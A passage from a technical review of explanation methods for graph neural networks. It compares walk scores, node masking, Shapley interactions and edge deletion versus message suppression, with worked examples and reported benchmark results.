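He and colleagues present an alternative that they describe as exact. The computation graph has no cycles, so they apply the standard longest-path algorithm for acyclic graphs. Working from the last layer to the first, the algorithm multiplies the gradient accumulated along each continuation by the node's state and keeps the continuation with the highest result. But it requires every arc to have a fixed length, and here an arc's contribution depends on the rest of the walk. In the example above, the algorithm also chooses d and misses the best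 walk, so it is not exact in general when nodes have more than one hidden unit.

On the infection graph it nevertheless worked very well. It recovered 99.07% of the true paths, compared with 91.12% for the approximate search, and both took about eight seconds on average. Three things limit what one can conclude from this:

- The comparison used plain gradients, which correspond to γ = 0, the setting where Xiong and colleagues had already found their search to be weak.
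- In a ReLU network without biases, the two searches compare the same quantity at every step when γ = 0, because the propagation matrices of Xiong and colleagues already include the node states. The gap therefore probably comes from biases or from details of the implementation.
- He and colleagues tested only nodes with a single true path, and most of those paths are short. A rough calculation from the graph settings, leaving out targets that are themselves infected, puts about a third of them at one arc, half at two, a sixth at three and only 2% at four.

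Recovering the true path is also a different goal from finding the highest-scoring walk. Listing all of the roughly 625 walks per target would have shown directly how often each search found the highest-scoring one.

Xiong and colleagues ran their own, harder infection test. In each of 100 simulated outbreaks, 2% of 1,000 people start infected, and at each of four time steps every carrier infects each neighbour with probability 0.6. A four-layer GCN predicted who would be infected at the end with 82.51% accuracy. Because the spread is random, even a predictor with full knowledge of the simulation reached only 83.1%. The five highest-scoring walks included the actual chain of infection in 94.22% of cases, close to what that predictor could achieve.

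For comparison, they built walks out of edge scores from integrated gradients, the best method that Faber and colleagues had found on a similar task. The results were clearly worse, whether they added or multiplied the scores along each walk. This is the best evidence here that walk scores contain information that edge scores lack, although a better way of combining edge scores might still do as well.

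The search is fast if one wants only a few walks. These are the times that Xiong and colleagues measured on a laptop processor:

| Method | Small benchmark graph | Infection graph |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate search, best walk | 0.003 s | 0.14 s |
| Approximate search, best 25 walks | 0.12 s | 1.2 s |
| Approximate search, best 1,000 walks | 2.6 s | 86 s |
| Integrated gradients on edges | 0.12 s | 0.51 s |
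| GNNExplainer | 0.37 s | 61 s |

### Scoring walks by removal

FlowX is the occlusion counterpart of these methods. Gui and colleagues, who call walks "message flows", object to GNN-LRP because it builds on Gradient × Input, which they say may respond too little to the network's learned weights. Occlusion cannot remove a single walk, however, because the smallest removable unit is an arc in one layer, and removing it destroys every walk that uses it.

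FlowX adapts the Shapley value. It removes all the arc copies one at a time, in random order. After each removal, it divides the change in the output equally among the walks that just disappeared. It repeats this for 50 random orders and averages the results.

The equal division introduces an error that more sampling cannot remove. Take the two-layer path v – u – w again, with its walks v→u→v, worth −2, and w→u→v, worth 3. Three arc copies matter, and each is equally likely to go first. If v→u or w→u in layer 1 goes first, the two walks disappear separately and each receives its correct value. If u→v in layer 2 goes first, both disappear together, the output falls by 1, and each receives 0.5. The averages are

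$$\frac{-2 - 2 + 0.5}{3} \approx -1.17 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3 + 3 + 0.5}{3} \approx 2.17$$

They add up to the output of 1, as they should, but the values for walks that share arcs have moved closer together. The true Shapley values of the two walks are −2 and 3, since each walk contributes the same amount whichever other walks are present.

After sampling, FlowX can also learn how much weight to give removals made early or late in the order. The user chooses whether this training finds arcs whose removal changes the prediction or arcs that are enough to preserve it.

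Gui and colleagues tested the method on artificial road maps with 20 junctions and 19 roads, where the label depends on whether more car routes or bicycle routes cross the busiest junction. Methods that score walks found all the true routes while selecting a smaller share of their candidates than methods that score edges. Part of that advantage comes from the measure, because an edge method has to select every road on the true routes out of only 19, whereas a walk method picks a few walks from a much larger number.

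A second experiment controls for more differences by comparing GNNExplainer with FlowMask, a variant of FlowX that has the same training objective as GNNExplainer but learns one number per walk instead of one per edge. FlowMask clearly beat GNNExplainer on seven of nine datasets when the aim was to change the prediction, and on six when the aim was to preserve it. This comparison still doesn't isolate the value of walks, because FlowMask turns its numbers into a separate mask for each layer, while GNNExplainer shares one mask across all layers. It would have been fairer to compare FlowMask with a method that learns a separate edge mask for each layer.

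Leaving aside pauses and overlaps, a target in the infection graph has about 450 arc copies in its computation graph, so FlowX needs more than 22,000 forward passes for 50 random orders, compared with about 450 for layerwise occlusion. A graphics processor can run many of the passes in parallel, but FlowX also has to store scores for every walk.

### Cutting the network short

Walk scores and layerwise edge scores explain the network's final output. *SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead explains what the network would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. It keeps the first few layers, attaches the original final classifier without retraining it, and searches for a subgraph that explains the shortened network's prediction.

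The explanation consists of explanatory nodes, which supply the evidence, and connectors, which only link the explanatory nodes to the target. In the infection task, s would be an explanatory node, and a and b would be connectors. A list of edge scores does not show which nodes are which.

SliceGX scores a set of explanatory nodes by combining how strongly they influence other nodes, estimated from Jacobians, with how varied their states are. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so it adds nodes greedily, two at a time, and is guaranteed to reach at least half the best possible score. This guarantee covers only the score, so the explanation may still be unfaithful. A separate check requires the full network and the shortened one to agree on the label. It also requires either that the subgraph preserve that label in both networks or that removing the subgraph change the label in both. If no small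 subgraph passes, the method returns the whole neighbourhood.

On Cora, with a three-layer GCN, removing SliceGX's explanation lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.71 on average, and keeping only the explanation lowered it by 0.05. For FlowX, the drops were 0.64 and 0.75. SliceGX was also 6 to 55 times faster than the other methods, and FlowX did not finish within 24 hours on a graph of 1.6 million nodes. But the explanations were large. Yu and colleagues allowed up to 5% of the graph's nodes, not counting connectors, so on Cora an explanation of one paper's label could include up to 135 papers plus connectors.

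The method's main use is debugging. In one example, a three-layer network labelled a fraudulent node as benign, although the versions cut off after one and two layers classified it correctly. The explanation for the third layer pointed to a benign node three hops away, and Yu and colleagues suggest retraining that layer or dropping it. Explanations for the first two layers would fail the check as they define it, because the shortened networks' predictions differ from the full network's. The subgraphs shown for those layers must therefore explain the shortened networks' own predictions.

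Another difficulty is that the final classifier was trained only on states from the fourth layer. In the infection task, evidence of s can't reach a target three arcs away before the third layer, so the networks cut off after one or two layers have no basis for predicting "3". The network cut off after three layers has all the evidence it needs, but if its prediction is still wrong, the reason may only be that the classifier wasn't trained on third-layer states.

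## Masking nodes whose receptive fields overlap

Many people who use a graph network want a score for each node, such as an atom or a paper, that shows how much the prediction relied on it. Occlusion computes this score by removing the node and running the network again. But a node both supplies its own features and passes on information from other nodes, so the score depends on which of these one removes.

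### Three ways to take out a node

- Zeroing sets the node's features to zero and leaves the node and its edges in place.
- Baseline masking replaces the features with other values, such as the average over all nodes in the graph.
- Deletion removes the node together with its edges, so messages can no longer pass through it.

In a linear network, zeroing gives the same scores as Gradient × Input at any depth. The output is linear in the features, which He and colleagues write as

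$$\Phi = \sum_{u} \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_u} \cdot x_u$$

Setting $x_u$ to zero removes one term of this sum. If we use a baseline $b$ instead of zero, the score becomes the derivative times $x_u - b$.

On the path v – u – w from the two-layer example, v has the feature −2 and w has 3. Suppose u has the feature 5, so the average of the three is 2. The prediction is for v, so deleting v would leave nothing to predict.

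| Node | Feature set to 0 | Feature set to the average, 2 | Node deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | −2 | −4 | – |
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Node u scores 0 in the first two columns because no two-step walk carries its feature to v. It scores 1 in the last column because both walks that reach v pass through u. In a linear sum network, deleting a node removes every walk that visits it, while zeroing its feature removes only the walks that start there. The difference between the two scores is the contribution the node relays from other nodes.

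In the middle column, the feature of u changes the scores of both other nodes, even though that feature never reaches the output. If u had the feature −1, the average would be 0 and the middle column would match the first.

A baseline of zero isn't neutral either. In the infection task, healthy nodes near the target are part of the evidence. If the features encode "healthy" as 0 and "infected" as 1, zeroing a healthy node changes nothing, so the explanation misses this evidence. If they encode the two states as (1, 0) and (0, 1), zeroing produces a node in neither state, and the output may change because the network never learned to handle such a node.

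Gradient × Input can also detect relays if one applies it to the hidden states as well as the features. After the first layer, u holds the value 1, and the derivative of the output with respect to that value is also 1, so the product equals the deletion score. Adding these products over the layers counts a walk once for each time it visits the node. As with edges, the total therefore exceeds or falls short of the deletion score when walks return to a node. *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence* (2024) presents NORA, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of deleting each node. It needs one forward and one backward pass for all nodes together, whereas actual deletion needs a forward pass per node.

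In a GCN, deletion has a further effect. For a linear version with k layers, *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) writes the change in the node representations as

$$\big(\hat A_{-i}^{\,k} - \hat A^{k}\big) X$$

where $\hat A$ is the matrix of message coefficients, $\hat A_{-i}$ the same matrix after the deletion of node i, and X holds the features. The k-th power adds up all k-step walks. Deleting i removes the walks through it and also changes the coefficients on the walks that remain, because its neighbours now have fewer neighbours.

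### How influence falls with distance

Ignoring distant nodes might save work. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the influence of node y on node x as the sum of the absolute derivatives of x's final state with respect to y's features. Dividing each node's influence on x by the total over all nodes gives a distribution.

They prove that for a k-layer GCN that averages over neighbours, the expected influence distribution equals the distribution of a k-step random walk from x. At each step, the walker is equally likely to move to any neighbour or stay put. The proof assumes that every path through the computation graph is active with the same probability, similar to the assumption He and colleagues made for ReLU units. Each path then contributes the same product of weight matrices, multiplied by one factor of 1/degree per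 step. The matrices cancel when the influence scores are normalised, and the product of the remaining factors is the probability that the walker takes that path.

On the path v – u – w, two steps of the random walk from v end at v with probability 5/12, at u with probability 5/12 and at w with probability 2/12. Because these probabilities depend on neither the features nor the learned weights, they are a good guide to what a typical network could draw on but don't explain well why a particular network gave a particular answer. Still, Xu and colleagues found that heat maps of influence in trained GCNs looked similar to the random-walk predictions. In the densely connected core of a social network, the walk soon reaches all nodes with almost equal probability, while in tree-like parts it stays local for longer.

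Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, give an upper bound that needs no assumption about random activations. Over-squashing is the loss of information from distant nodes when a network has to compress messages from many of them into states of fixed size. Let s be k hops from i in a k-layer network, and let α and β be limits on the derivatives of the update and message functions. Then

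$$\big|\partial h_i^{(k)} / \partial x_s\big| \;\le\; (\alpha\beta)^k \, \big(\hat A^k\big)_{is}$$

The last factor depends only on the graph. Between the ends of a $k$-hop chain it is $1/(2\cdot 3^{k-1})$, or about 0.019 at four hops. In a binary tree, each further hop divides the factor by 4, because an inner node has a parent, two children and a link to itself, but Topping and colleagues give the chain's value for the tree. They also prove that the worst bottlenecks arise at edges that bridge otherwise separate neighbourhoods.

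### Does a small gradient mean a small effect?

If the bound on the gradient is tiny, occluding the feature of s by setting it to zero must also have a tiny effect on i's state. The bound holds at every input, so one can integrate the gradient as the feature shrinks to zero, and the total change in i's state is at most the bound times the size of the feature.

A tiny gradient at the actual input does not guarantee a small effect, because a saturated unit along the way can hide a large one. Distance makes this more likely only because a signal from further away passes through more units that could be saturated.

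The bound can also be too loose to be useful. With αβ = 3, it stays at 1.5 however long the chain is, because the learned functions can amplify a signal as fast as the averaging dilutes it. In a network that sums its messages, the graph's factor doesn't shrink, because it counts walks and there is always at least one. The four-layer infection network sums its messages, and it classified every node correctly, including those four hops from the nearest infection.

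Even when each distant feature has a small effect, distant nodes can have a large combined effect because there are often many of them. In a well-connected graph of 1,000 nodes, each may account for a tenth of a percent of the influence, so ignoring all the distant ones would ignore nearly all of it. The bound also applies only to features, so it does not limit the effect of deleting a node that relays information. A node at the end of a bridge may have an unimportant feature but carry all the information from the other side.

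So how far do trained networks actually reach? Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, measure this with the average distance of the other nodes from u, weighted by their influence:

$$\hat\rho_u = \frac{\sum_v \left|\partial h_u/\partial x_v\right|\, d(u,v)}{\sum_v \left|\partial h_u/\partial x_v\right|}$$

For v on the three-node path, the random-walk influences give 0.75 hops. Bamberger and colleagues applied the measure to two tasks from the Long Range Graph Benchmark, a 2022 collection that many papers use to show that a model handles distant information. The tasks are labeling regions in an image (VOCSuperpixels) and predicting the functions of a peptide (Peptides-func). GPS is a model that combines message passing with attention between all pairs of nodes.

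| | VOCSuperpixels | Peptides-func |
|---|---|---|
| Range of a GCN, in hops | 2.32 | 1.04 |
| Range of GPS, in hops | 9.15 | 19.08 |
| Average distance between nodes | 10.74 | 20.89 |

On VOCSuperpixels, models with a longer range performed better. On the peptides, models with a shorter range performed better, and the GCN did well with an average range of one hop, so that task seems to be largely local. The range of GPS is close to the average distance between nodes on both datasets, which suggests that its attention is nearly uniform.

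Because the range is still measured with gradients, a distant node whose signal saturates a unit adds nothing to it, even if removing that node would drastically change the prediction. An average of 1.04 hops can also hide a few distant atoms that matter a great deal to the prediction for one molecule. I would trust the measure to compare architectures on a task, but not to decide which nodes an explanation can leave out.

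### Shapley values and interactions

Receptive fields allow a stricter argument that uses no gradients or approximation. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* for predictions about whole graphs, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

Let ν(T) be the network's output when the nodes in the set T keep their features and all others receive a baseline. Muschalik and colleagues use the average feature vector of the graph. They prefer this to deletion because networks trained on molecules tend to perform poorly on fragments of them. The Shapley value of node i averages the effect of unmasking it over all the orders in which one could unmask the n nodes:

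$$\phi(i) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{\nu(T \cup i) - \nu(T)}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

The Shapley values of the nodes add up to ν(N) − ν(∅), where N is the set of all nodes. This is the output on the real graph minus the output with every node masked.

A single number per node can't show which nodes work together. The Möbius interaction of a set S isolates the part of the output that requires all of S:

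$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\nu(T)$$

For two nodes this is ν({i, j}) − ν({i}) − ν({j}) + ν(∅), the joint effect beyond the two separate ones. Adding up m(S) over all subsets of T gives back ν(T), so nothing gets lost. Both kinds of node score follow directly:

$$\mathrm{Occ}(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} m(S), \qquad \phi(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

Occlusion gives every member of a set the full interaction, while the Shapley value divides it equally. In a linear network all interactions between two or more nodes are zero, so the two methods agree with each other and with the gradient. They part in the two small nonlinear examples from earlier, where a and b are now the features of two nodes and the baseline is zero:

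| | min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1 | ReLU(a − b) at a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions: a alone, b alone, the pair | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Occlusion scores of a and b | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Shapley values of a and b | ½, ½ | ½, −½ |

The negative interaction in the first column reflects redundancy. In the second column, it reflects b suppressing a. Integrated gradients did not reveal this suppression because they gave both inputs a score of zero. The Shapley value does reveal it because a is unmasked before b in some of the orders.

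Shapley interactions of order k fall between one score per node and one per set, by scoring sets of up to k nodes. They spread any interaction among more than k nodes over those sets, so that the scores still add up. They equal the Shapley values when k = 1 and the Möbius interactions when k = n.

### Which nodes can interact

Computing all this by brute force requires running the network once for each of the $2^n$ sets of nodes, or about a billion times for a molecule with 30 atoms. Muschalik and colleagues prove that most of the interactions are exactly zero. In a network with ℓ message-passing layers, m(S) can be nonzero only if some node's receptive field contains all of S.

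1. Masking a node more than ℓ hops from i leaves the final state of i unchanged.
2. Suppose S contains such a node, j. The subsets of S come in pairs, one with j and one without. Both produce the same state at i but enter the sum for m(S) with opposite signs, so they cancel.
3. If the readout is linear, the output is a weighted sum of the final node states, and its interactions are the same weighted sum of theirs. When S fits into no receptive field, every term is zero.

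The first step requires masking that has no effect beyond ℓ hops. Replacing a node's features with baseline values meets this condition. Deleting a node in a GCN does not quite meet it, because removing a node ℓ + 1 hops from i changes the degree of its neighbour, and with it a coefficient on a message that reaches i. The last step requires sum or mean pooling followed by a linear layer, and applies to class scores, not probabilities. Muschalik and colleagues argue that such readouts are the norm in benchmarks and sacrifice little accuracy.

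Two nodes can interact when they are up to 2ℓ hops apart, since a node halfway between them may receive information from both. A larger set may have no joint interaction even if every pair in it can interact. For example, in a one-layer network on a six-membered ring with atoms numbered 1 to 6 in order, any two of atoms 1, 3 and 5 can interact because they have a common neighbour. But no atom is within one hop of all three, so their three-way interaction is zero.

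Under a linear readout, the effect of masking two nodes more than 2ℓ hops apart is exactly the sum of the effects of masking each alone. Plain occlusion can therefore miss a node's importance because of a redundant partner only if the partner is within 2ℓ hops. The networks of Matuszek and colleagues had nonlinear readouts, so two copies of a pattern at opposite ends of a molecule could each make the other look unimportant.

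To test the effect of a nonlinear readout, Muschalik and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs on a mutagenicity dataset, one with a linear readout and one with a small neural network in its place. Their accuracy was comparable, but the second network had interactions between atoms that no single receptive field contains together. Nonlinear functions can create such interactions. For example, if p and q come from distant parts of the graph, (p + q)² contains the product 2pq. Muschalik and colleagues warn that many Shapley-based explanation methods for graphs implicitly treat these interactions as negligible.

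### The saving, and what depth does to it

The algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, runs the network once for every set that fits into some receptive field. That is enough, because m(S) requires only subsets of S, and these fit into the same receptive field. The number of runs is at most

$$\sum_{i} 2^{|N_i^{(\ell)}|}$$

where $N_i^{(\ell)}$ is the set of nodes within ℓ hops of i. It grows linearly with the size of the graph if the receptive fields stay the same size, but exponentially with the size of the largest one.

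A chain of 30 nodes makes a convenient check. Counting the sets that fit gives 116 runs for one layer, 432 for two and 1,600 for three, instead of a billion. Real molecules branch, so they need more. For one mutagenic molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs. These are the approximate factors by which it reduced the number of runs on five datasets, next to the accuracy of the GCNs:

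| Dataset | Average nodes | Saving at 1, 2, 3 layers | GCN accuracy at 1, 2, 3 layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | 10⁴, 10³, 10² | 84.2, 88.6, 90.4 |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 10⁵, 10⁴, 10² | 77.8, 80.7, 80.3 |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 10⁵, 10³, 10² | 75.2, 71.1, 74.0 |
| BZR | 35.8 | 10⁸, 10⁶, 10⁴ | 90.1, 87.7, 90.2 |
| COX2 | 41.2 | 10⁹, 10⁸, 10⁶ | 87.2, 86.1, 87.2 |

Each added layer multiplies the number of model runs by ten or more, but clearly improves accuracy only on the benzene task. Even after the saving, a typical benzene graph with a three-layer network needs roughly ten thousand runs, whereas simple occlusion, which masks each atom once, needs about twenty. When the exact calculation would take too many runs, GraphSHAP-IQ can leave out interactions among more than a chosen number of nodes, which works well if those interactions are weak.

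The saving also depends on explaining a prediction about a whole graph. A prediction about a single node has only one receptive field, and all the nodes in it may interact. In the infection graphs, a target node has a few hundred nodes within four hops, which is too many to compute exact Shapley values.

In the mutagenic molecule, the scores highlighted the NO₂ groups, a known cause of mutations. The largest contributions came from combinations of nitrogen and oxygen rather than from nitrogen alone. Occluding single atoms would also have given the nitrogen a high score, but could not have shown that its contribution depends on the oxygen.

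The benzene task is to predict whether a molecule contains a ring of six carbon atoms with alternating bonds. In a benzene molecule with 21 atoms, the largest positive interaction was the six-way interaction among the ring atoms. By the theorem, a network needs at least three layers to produce this interaction, because with two layers each ring atom's receptive field contains only five of the six. A shallower network has to identify the ring from smaller pieces. This is consistent with the lower accuracy at one and two layers, although extra layers also add other kinds of capacity.

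Pyridine has the same ring with one nitrogen in it, and the network correctly rejected it. The Shapley values attributed the rejection to the nitrogen. Its interaction as a single atom was zero, so its entire score came from combinations with other atoms. I find this the most convincing of the examples, since a nonzero score for the nitrogen alone would have suggested that the network simply checks for nitrogen.

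Muschalik and colleagues found a simpler pattern when they explained predictions of how far chlorine had spread in a water network. Contributions of single nodes dominated, and they moved downstream with the flow over time. Where interactions between nodes are this small, occlusion and Shapley values should nearly coincide, so the extra model runs for Shapley values add little.

### Averaging gradients instead

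Integrated gradients can divide up joint effects with less computation. Applied to node features, they give the Aumann–Shapley value, the counterpart of the Shapley value for inputs that can vary continuously. For example, suppose a unit adds two features to get $z$ and returns $z + z^2$. If the features are 1 and 2, $z$ is 3 and the output is 12.

| Method | Score of the node with feature 1 | Score of the node with feature 2 | Total |
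|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Occlusion by zeroing | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The last two rows match because the only joint term is a product of the two features, which both methods split equally. In deeper networks, the two methods give different results for terms such as $x_1^2 x_2$, as they did for walks that repeat an edge.

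Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object that integrated gradients follows a straight line from baseline to input, which a graph does not have. Their method picks a node far from the target as the baseline and follows the shortest paths between the two. At each step it multiplies the change in features from one node to the next by the gradient there, then sums the results over all the paths. If there are several shortest paths, the total counts the change in output once per path, so the attributions do not satisfy ordinary completeness, which requires them to sum to that change. They prove a path-wise version instead, but the proof omits a division by path length that appears in the definition.

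The comparison used a three-layer GCN and four synthetic graphs with planted patterns shaped like a house or a circle. Each method was judged by its fidelity, defined here as the drop in the predicted probability after zeroing the features of the nodes that the method scored highest.

| Synthetic graph | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Graph-based integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| House, high homophily | −0.055 | 0.023 |
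| House, low homophily | −0.040 | 0.056 |
| Circle, high homophily | −0.038 | 0.042 |
| Circle, low homophily | −0.177 | 0.011 |

Negative fidelity means that the network's confidence rose after the supposedly important nodes were removed. The zero baseline also produced negative fidelity on the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and Simpson and colleagues conclude that this baseline picks the wrong nodes.

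That result is surprising because integrated gradients with a zero baseline divide up the change in output that zeroing all the features would cause, and the test also zeroes features. In a linear network, a node's score equals the drop in the class score when its features are zeroed, so removing nodes with positive scores can only lower the class score. The negative values must therefore come from nonlinearity or from the procedure applied to the scores. One possible cause is rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 before applying a threshold of 0.8. If all the scores in a graph are negative, the least negative one becomes 1, and zeroing that node raises the output, as expected from its original negative score.

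The gains of the graph-based method are also small, at most 0.056 in probability. On Cora, its explanations covered about 18% of the nodes. Integrated gradients from a baseline of the input plus random noise covered only 9% and scored slightly higher (0.0079 against 0.0067). Zeroing features also leaves the house or circle in place, so a method that correctly identified relay nodes could still score poorly on this test. The figures are a good reason to distrust the zero baseline by default, but they are weak evidence for the graph-based alternative.

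The polynomial networks of Feng and colleagues address a narrower problem, the error from averaging a limited number of slopes. Each block at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so after L blocks the output has degree at most $2^L$ in the features, and its slope along the straight path has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses both the points and their weights, averages any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly with m points. Four blocks therefore need eight evaluations, and in the experiments the completeness error fell to rounding error at eight.

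Accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of an ordinary GIN on four of the five datasets, and rose from 83.6% to 84.3% on the fifth, BACE. These losses are small, but getting exact scores means training a different network, because the guarantee fails with ReLU units, batch normalisation or attention, and for probabilities instead of class scores. For a four-block network, eight forward and backward passes give all the node scores, whereas exact Shapley values could take millions of runs. Ten blocks would need 512 evaluations, but the number does not depend on the size of the graph or its receptive fields. The passes do not give the interactions, and the baseline still has to be chosen. On the path v – u – w, the exact score of the relay u is still 0.

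## Degree normalization and attention: what removing an edge changes

In a GCN or a GAT, removing an edge removes its message and can also change the coefficients on other messages. The simplest case is a node that averages the messages it receives. If three edges bring it the messages 6, 3 and 0, its output is 3. Removing the third edge raises the output to 4.5, even though that edge's message was 0, because the other two messages are now weighted by 1/2 instead of 1/3.

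Suppose a node averages three messages, 6, 3 and 0, so its output is 3. Deleting the edge that carries the 0 raises the output to 4.5, because the node now averages only 6 and 3. Keeping the edge but setting its message to zero changes nothing, because the message was already zero. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) centers on this difference between structural deletion and message suppression. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph, including degrees, normalization and attention. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged.

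### An edge that matters without carrying anything

Each kind of removal has its own occlusion score and its own gradient:

| Message | Occlusion by deletion | Gradient for deletion | Occlusion by suppression | Gradient for suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The two gradients differ because their gates sit in different places. For suppression, the gate multiplies the message and the node still divides by 3. For deletion, the gate also has to count towards the number of messages:

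$$\Phi_{\text{suppression}} = \frac{\sum_u \omega_u m_u}{3}, \qquad \Phi_{\text{deletion}} = \frac{\sum_u \omega_u m_u}{\sum_u \omega_u}$$

The first expression is linear in each gate, so occlusion and the gradient are equal. The second is nonlinear. With n messages, its gradient for an edge at the intact graph is that edge's message minus the average, divided by n, whereas the occlusion score is the same difference divided by n − 1. The two scores therefore always have the same sign here, and the edge order is the same under both.

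Suppose someone computes occlusion by deleting edges and gradients with a gate on the messages. Occlusion gives scores of 1.5, 0 and −1.5, while the gradients are 2, 1 and 0. Most of this difference comes from removing different things, rather than from the choice between occlusion and gradients. If both methods use the same kind of removal, their scores differ only by a constant factor of 1.5 under deletion and are identical under suppression.

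An edge's deletion score depends on how far its message is from the node's average, while its suppression score depends on how far the message is from zero. The two methods can therefore rank edges that point to different nodes in different orders. Suppose the output also includes a second node, which averages three messages of 9. Under suppression, each of its edges scores 3, more than any edge of the first node. Under deletion, each scores 0, because the average of the two remaining messages is still 9.

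With attention, even the edges into a single node can change places. Let a node give the messages 6, 3 and 0 the attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an output of 4.5. Suppressing an edge with weight $a$ and message $m$ lowers the output by $am$. Deleting it makes the remaining weights grow until they add up to one again, and lowers the output by

$$\frac{a\,(m - 4.5)}{1 - a}$$

The scores under suppression are 3.6, 0.9 and 0. Under deletion they are 2.25, −0.64 and −0.5, so the edge with the message 3 goes from supporting the output to opposing it and drops from second place to last.

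### When the two removals coincide

Di Mauro and colleagues give two conditions that together make the removals equivalent:

- Adding zero messages never changes the aggregate. A sum meets this condition. A mean doesn't, because zeros count in the denominator, and neither does a maximum, because a zero beats any negative message.
- The coefficient on a message does not depend on which other edges exist. Coefficients fixed at 1 meet this condition, while degree normalization and attention weights do not.

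If every layer meets both conditions and the readout uses only the final node states, the two kinds of removal give the same output for any graph, weights and set of removed edges. This can be proved layer by layer.

1. Neither removal touches the node features, so before the first layer all states are equal.
2. Suppose the states are equal before some layer. Then the surviving edges carry the same messages in both cases, and by the second condition they carry them with the same coefficients.
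3. The only remaining difference is that suppression adds some zeros to the aggregate. By the first condition these have no effect, so the states are also equal after the layer.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A layer that multiplies every message by the number of incoming edges and then takes the mean breaks both conditions, but the two violations cancel and the result is a plain sum.

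GIN meets both conditions. GCN and GATv2, a revised form of GAT, fail the second, and mean aggregation fails the first. To check that such failures can matter, Di Mauro and colleagues ran untrained networks with random weights on a small irregular graph, removed every possible set of edges, and recorded the largest difference in the output. GraphSAGE in the table can aggregate with either a sum or a mean.

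| Network | Zeros have no effect | Coefficients ignore other edges | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with a mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

The two GraphSAGE networks share their weights, so the gap of 0.410 comes entirely from replacing the sum with a mean. The sizes are weak evidence about trained networks, and they don't show that attention is worse than degree normalization, since another random draw could reverse the order.

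He and colleagues develop their theory for sum aggregation, where "removing an edge" has only one meaning. They show that layerwise occlusion equals the layerwise gradient. This result also holds for a linear GCN under message suppression, because fixed coefficients act like fixed edge weights. It doesn't hold under structural deletion, which made the two scores differ by a factor of 1.5 in a single averaging layer.

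### How the gap spreads through the layers

In the first layer, the removed edges contribute nothing under either removal. The whole gap comes from the edges that survive. If $c$ is a surviving edge's old coefficient, $c'$ its new one after deletion and $\psi_u$ the message from u, then for sum aggregation the two results at node v differ by

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{surviving}} (c'_{uv} - c_{uv})\,\psi_u$$

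An average is a sum with the coefficient 1/n on every message, so the formula also covers the opening example. Deleting the edge with the message 0 raises the other two coefficients from 1/3 to 1/2, so the gap is (1/6)(6 + 3) = 1.5, the difference between 4.5 and 3. A larger shift in the coefficients does not always produce a larger gap, because messages of opposite sign can cancel.

A GCN spreads the change further, since its coefficients depend on the degrees of both ends of an arc. PyTorch Geometric's source code for the GCN layer computes a node's degree as its number of incoming arcs plus one for the self-loop. If only the arc w→u is deleted from the path v – u – w, the degree of u falls from 3 to 2. The coefficients on v→u, u→v and u→w all rise from 0.41 to 0.50, and the self-loop coefficient at u rises from 0.33 to 0.50. If u has the feature 5, the state of v after one layer changes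 by about 0.46, even though w's features cannot reach v in one layer. Under suppression, the state of v would not change. As with node deletion, the effect comes from one hop outside the receptive field.

From the second layer on, the gap has two parts. Writing $\psi'_u$ for the message from u after deletion and $\psi_u$ for the one after suppression, the difference at v is

$$\sum_{u\ \text{surviving}} \Big[(c'_{uv} - c_{uv})\,\psi'_u \;+\; c_{uv}\,(\psi'_u - \psi_u)\Big]$$

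After the first layer, removing an edge affects each layer's output in two ways. The layer uses different coefficients, and it receives states that the previous layer has already changed. These changes in state spread outwards by one hop per layer. Attention weights depend on the nodes' states, so they can change even at a node whose own edges are all intact.

The gap can shrink or disappear with depth. In the opening example, the node's state is 4.5 after deletion of the third edge and 3 after suppression, a gap of 1.5. A unit in the next layer that computes ReLU(state − 4) returns 0.5 after deletion and 0 after suppression, which reduces the gap to 0.5. A unit that computes ReLU(3 − state) returns 0 in both cases, which removes the gap.

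### Rankings built with one removal and scored with the other

An explanation method must remove or weaken edges to produce its scores, and deletion fidelity, the usual test of those scores, removes edges again. Each step can use either of the two kinds of removal, and Di Mauro and colleagues tested every combination.

They computed integrated gradients in two ways. The structural version gates each arc before the degrees or attention weights are computed, and the message version gates the finished message. Both integration paths end at the intact graph but start from different baselines. In a GCN with no edges, a node keeps its own features in full, but if the messages are all set to zero instead, node u of the three-node path would keep only a third of them, because its self-loop still has the coefficient from the intact graph.

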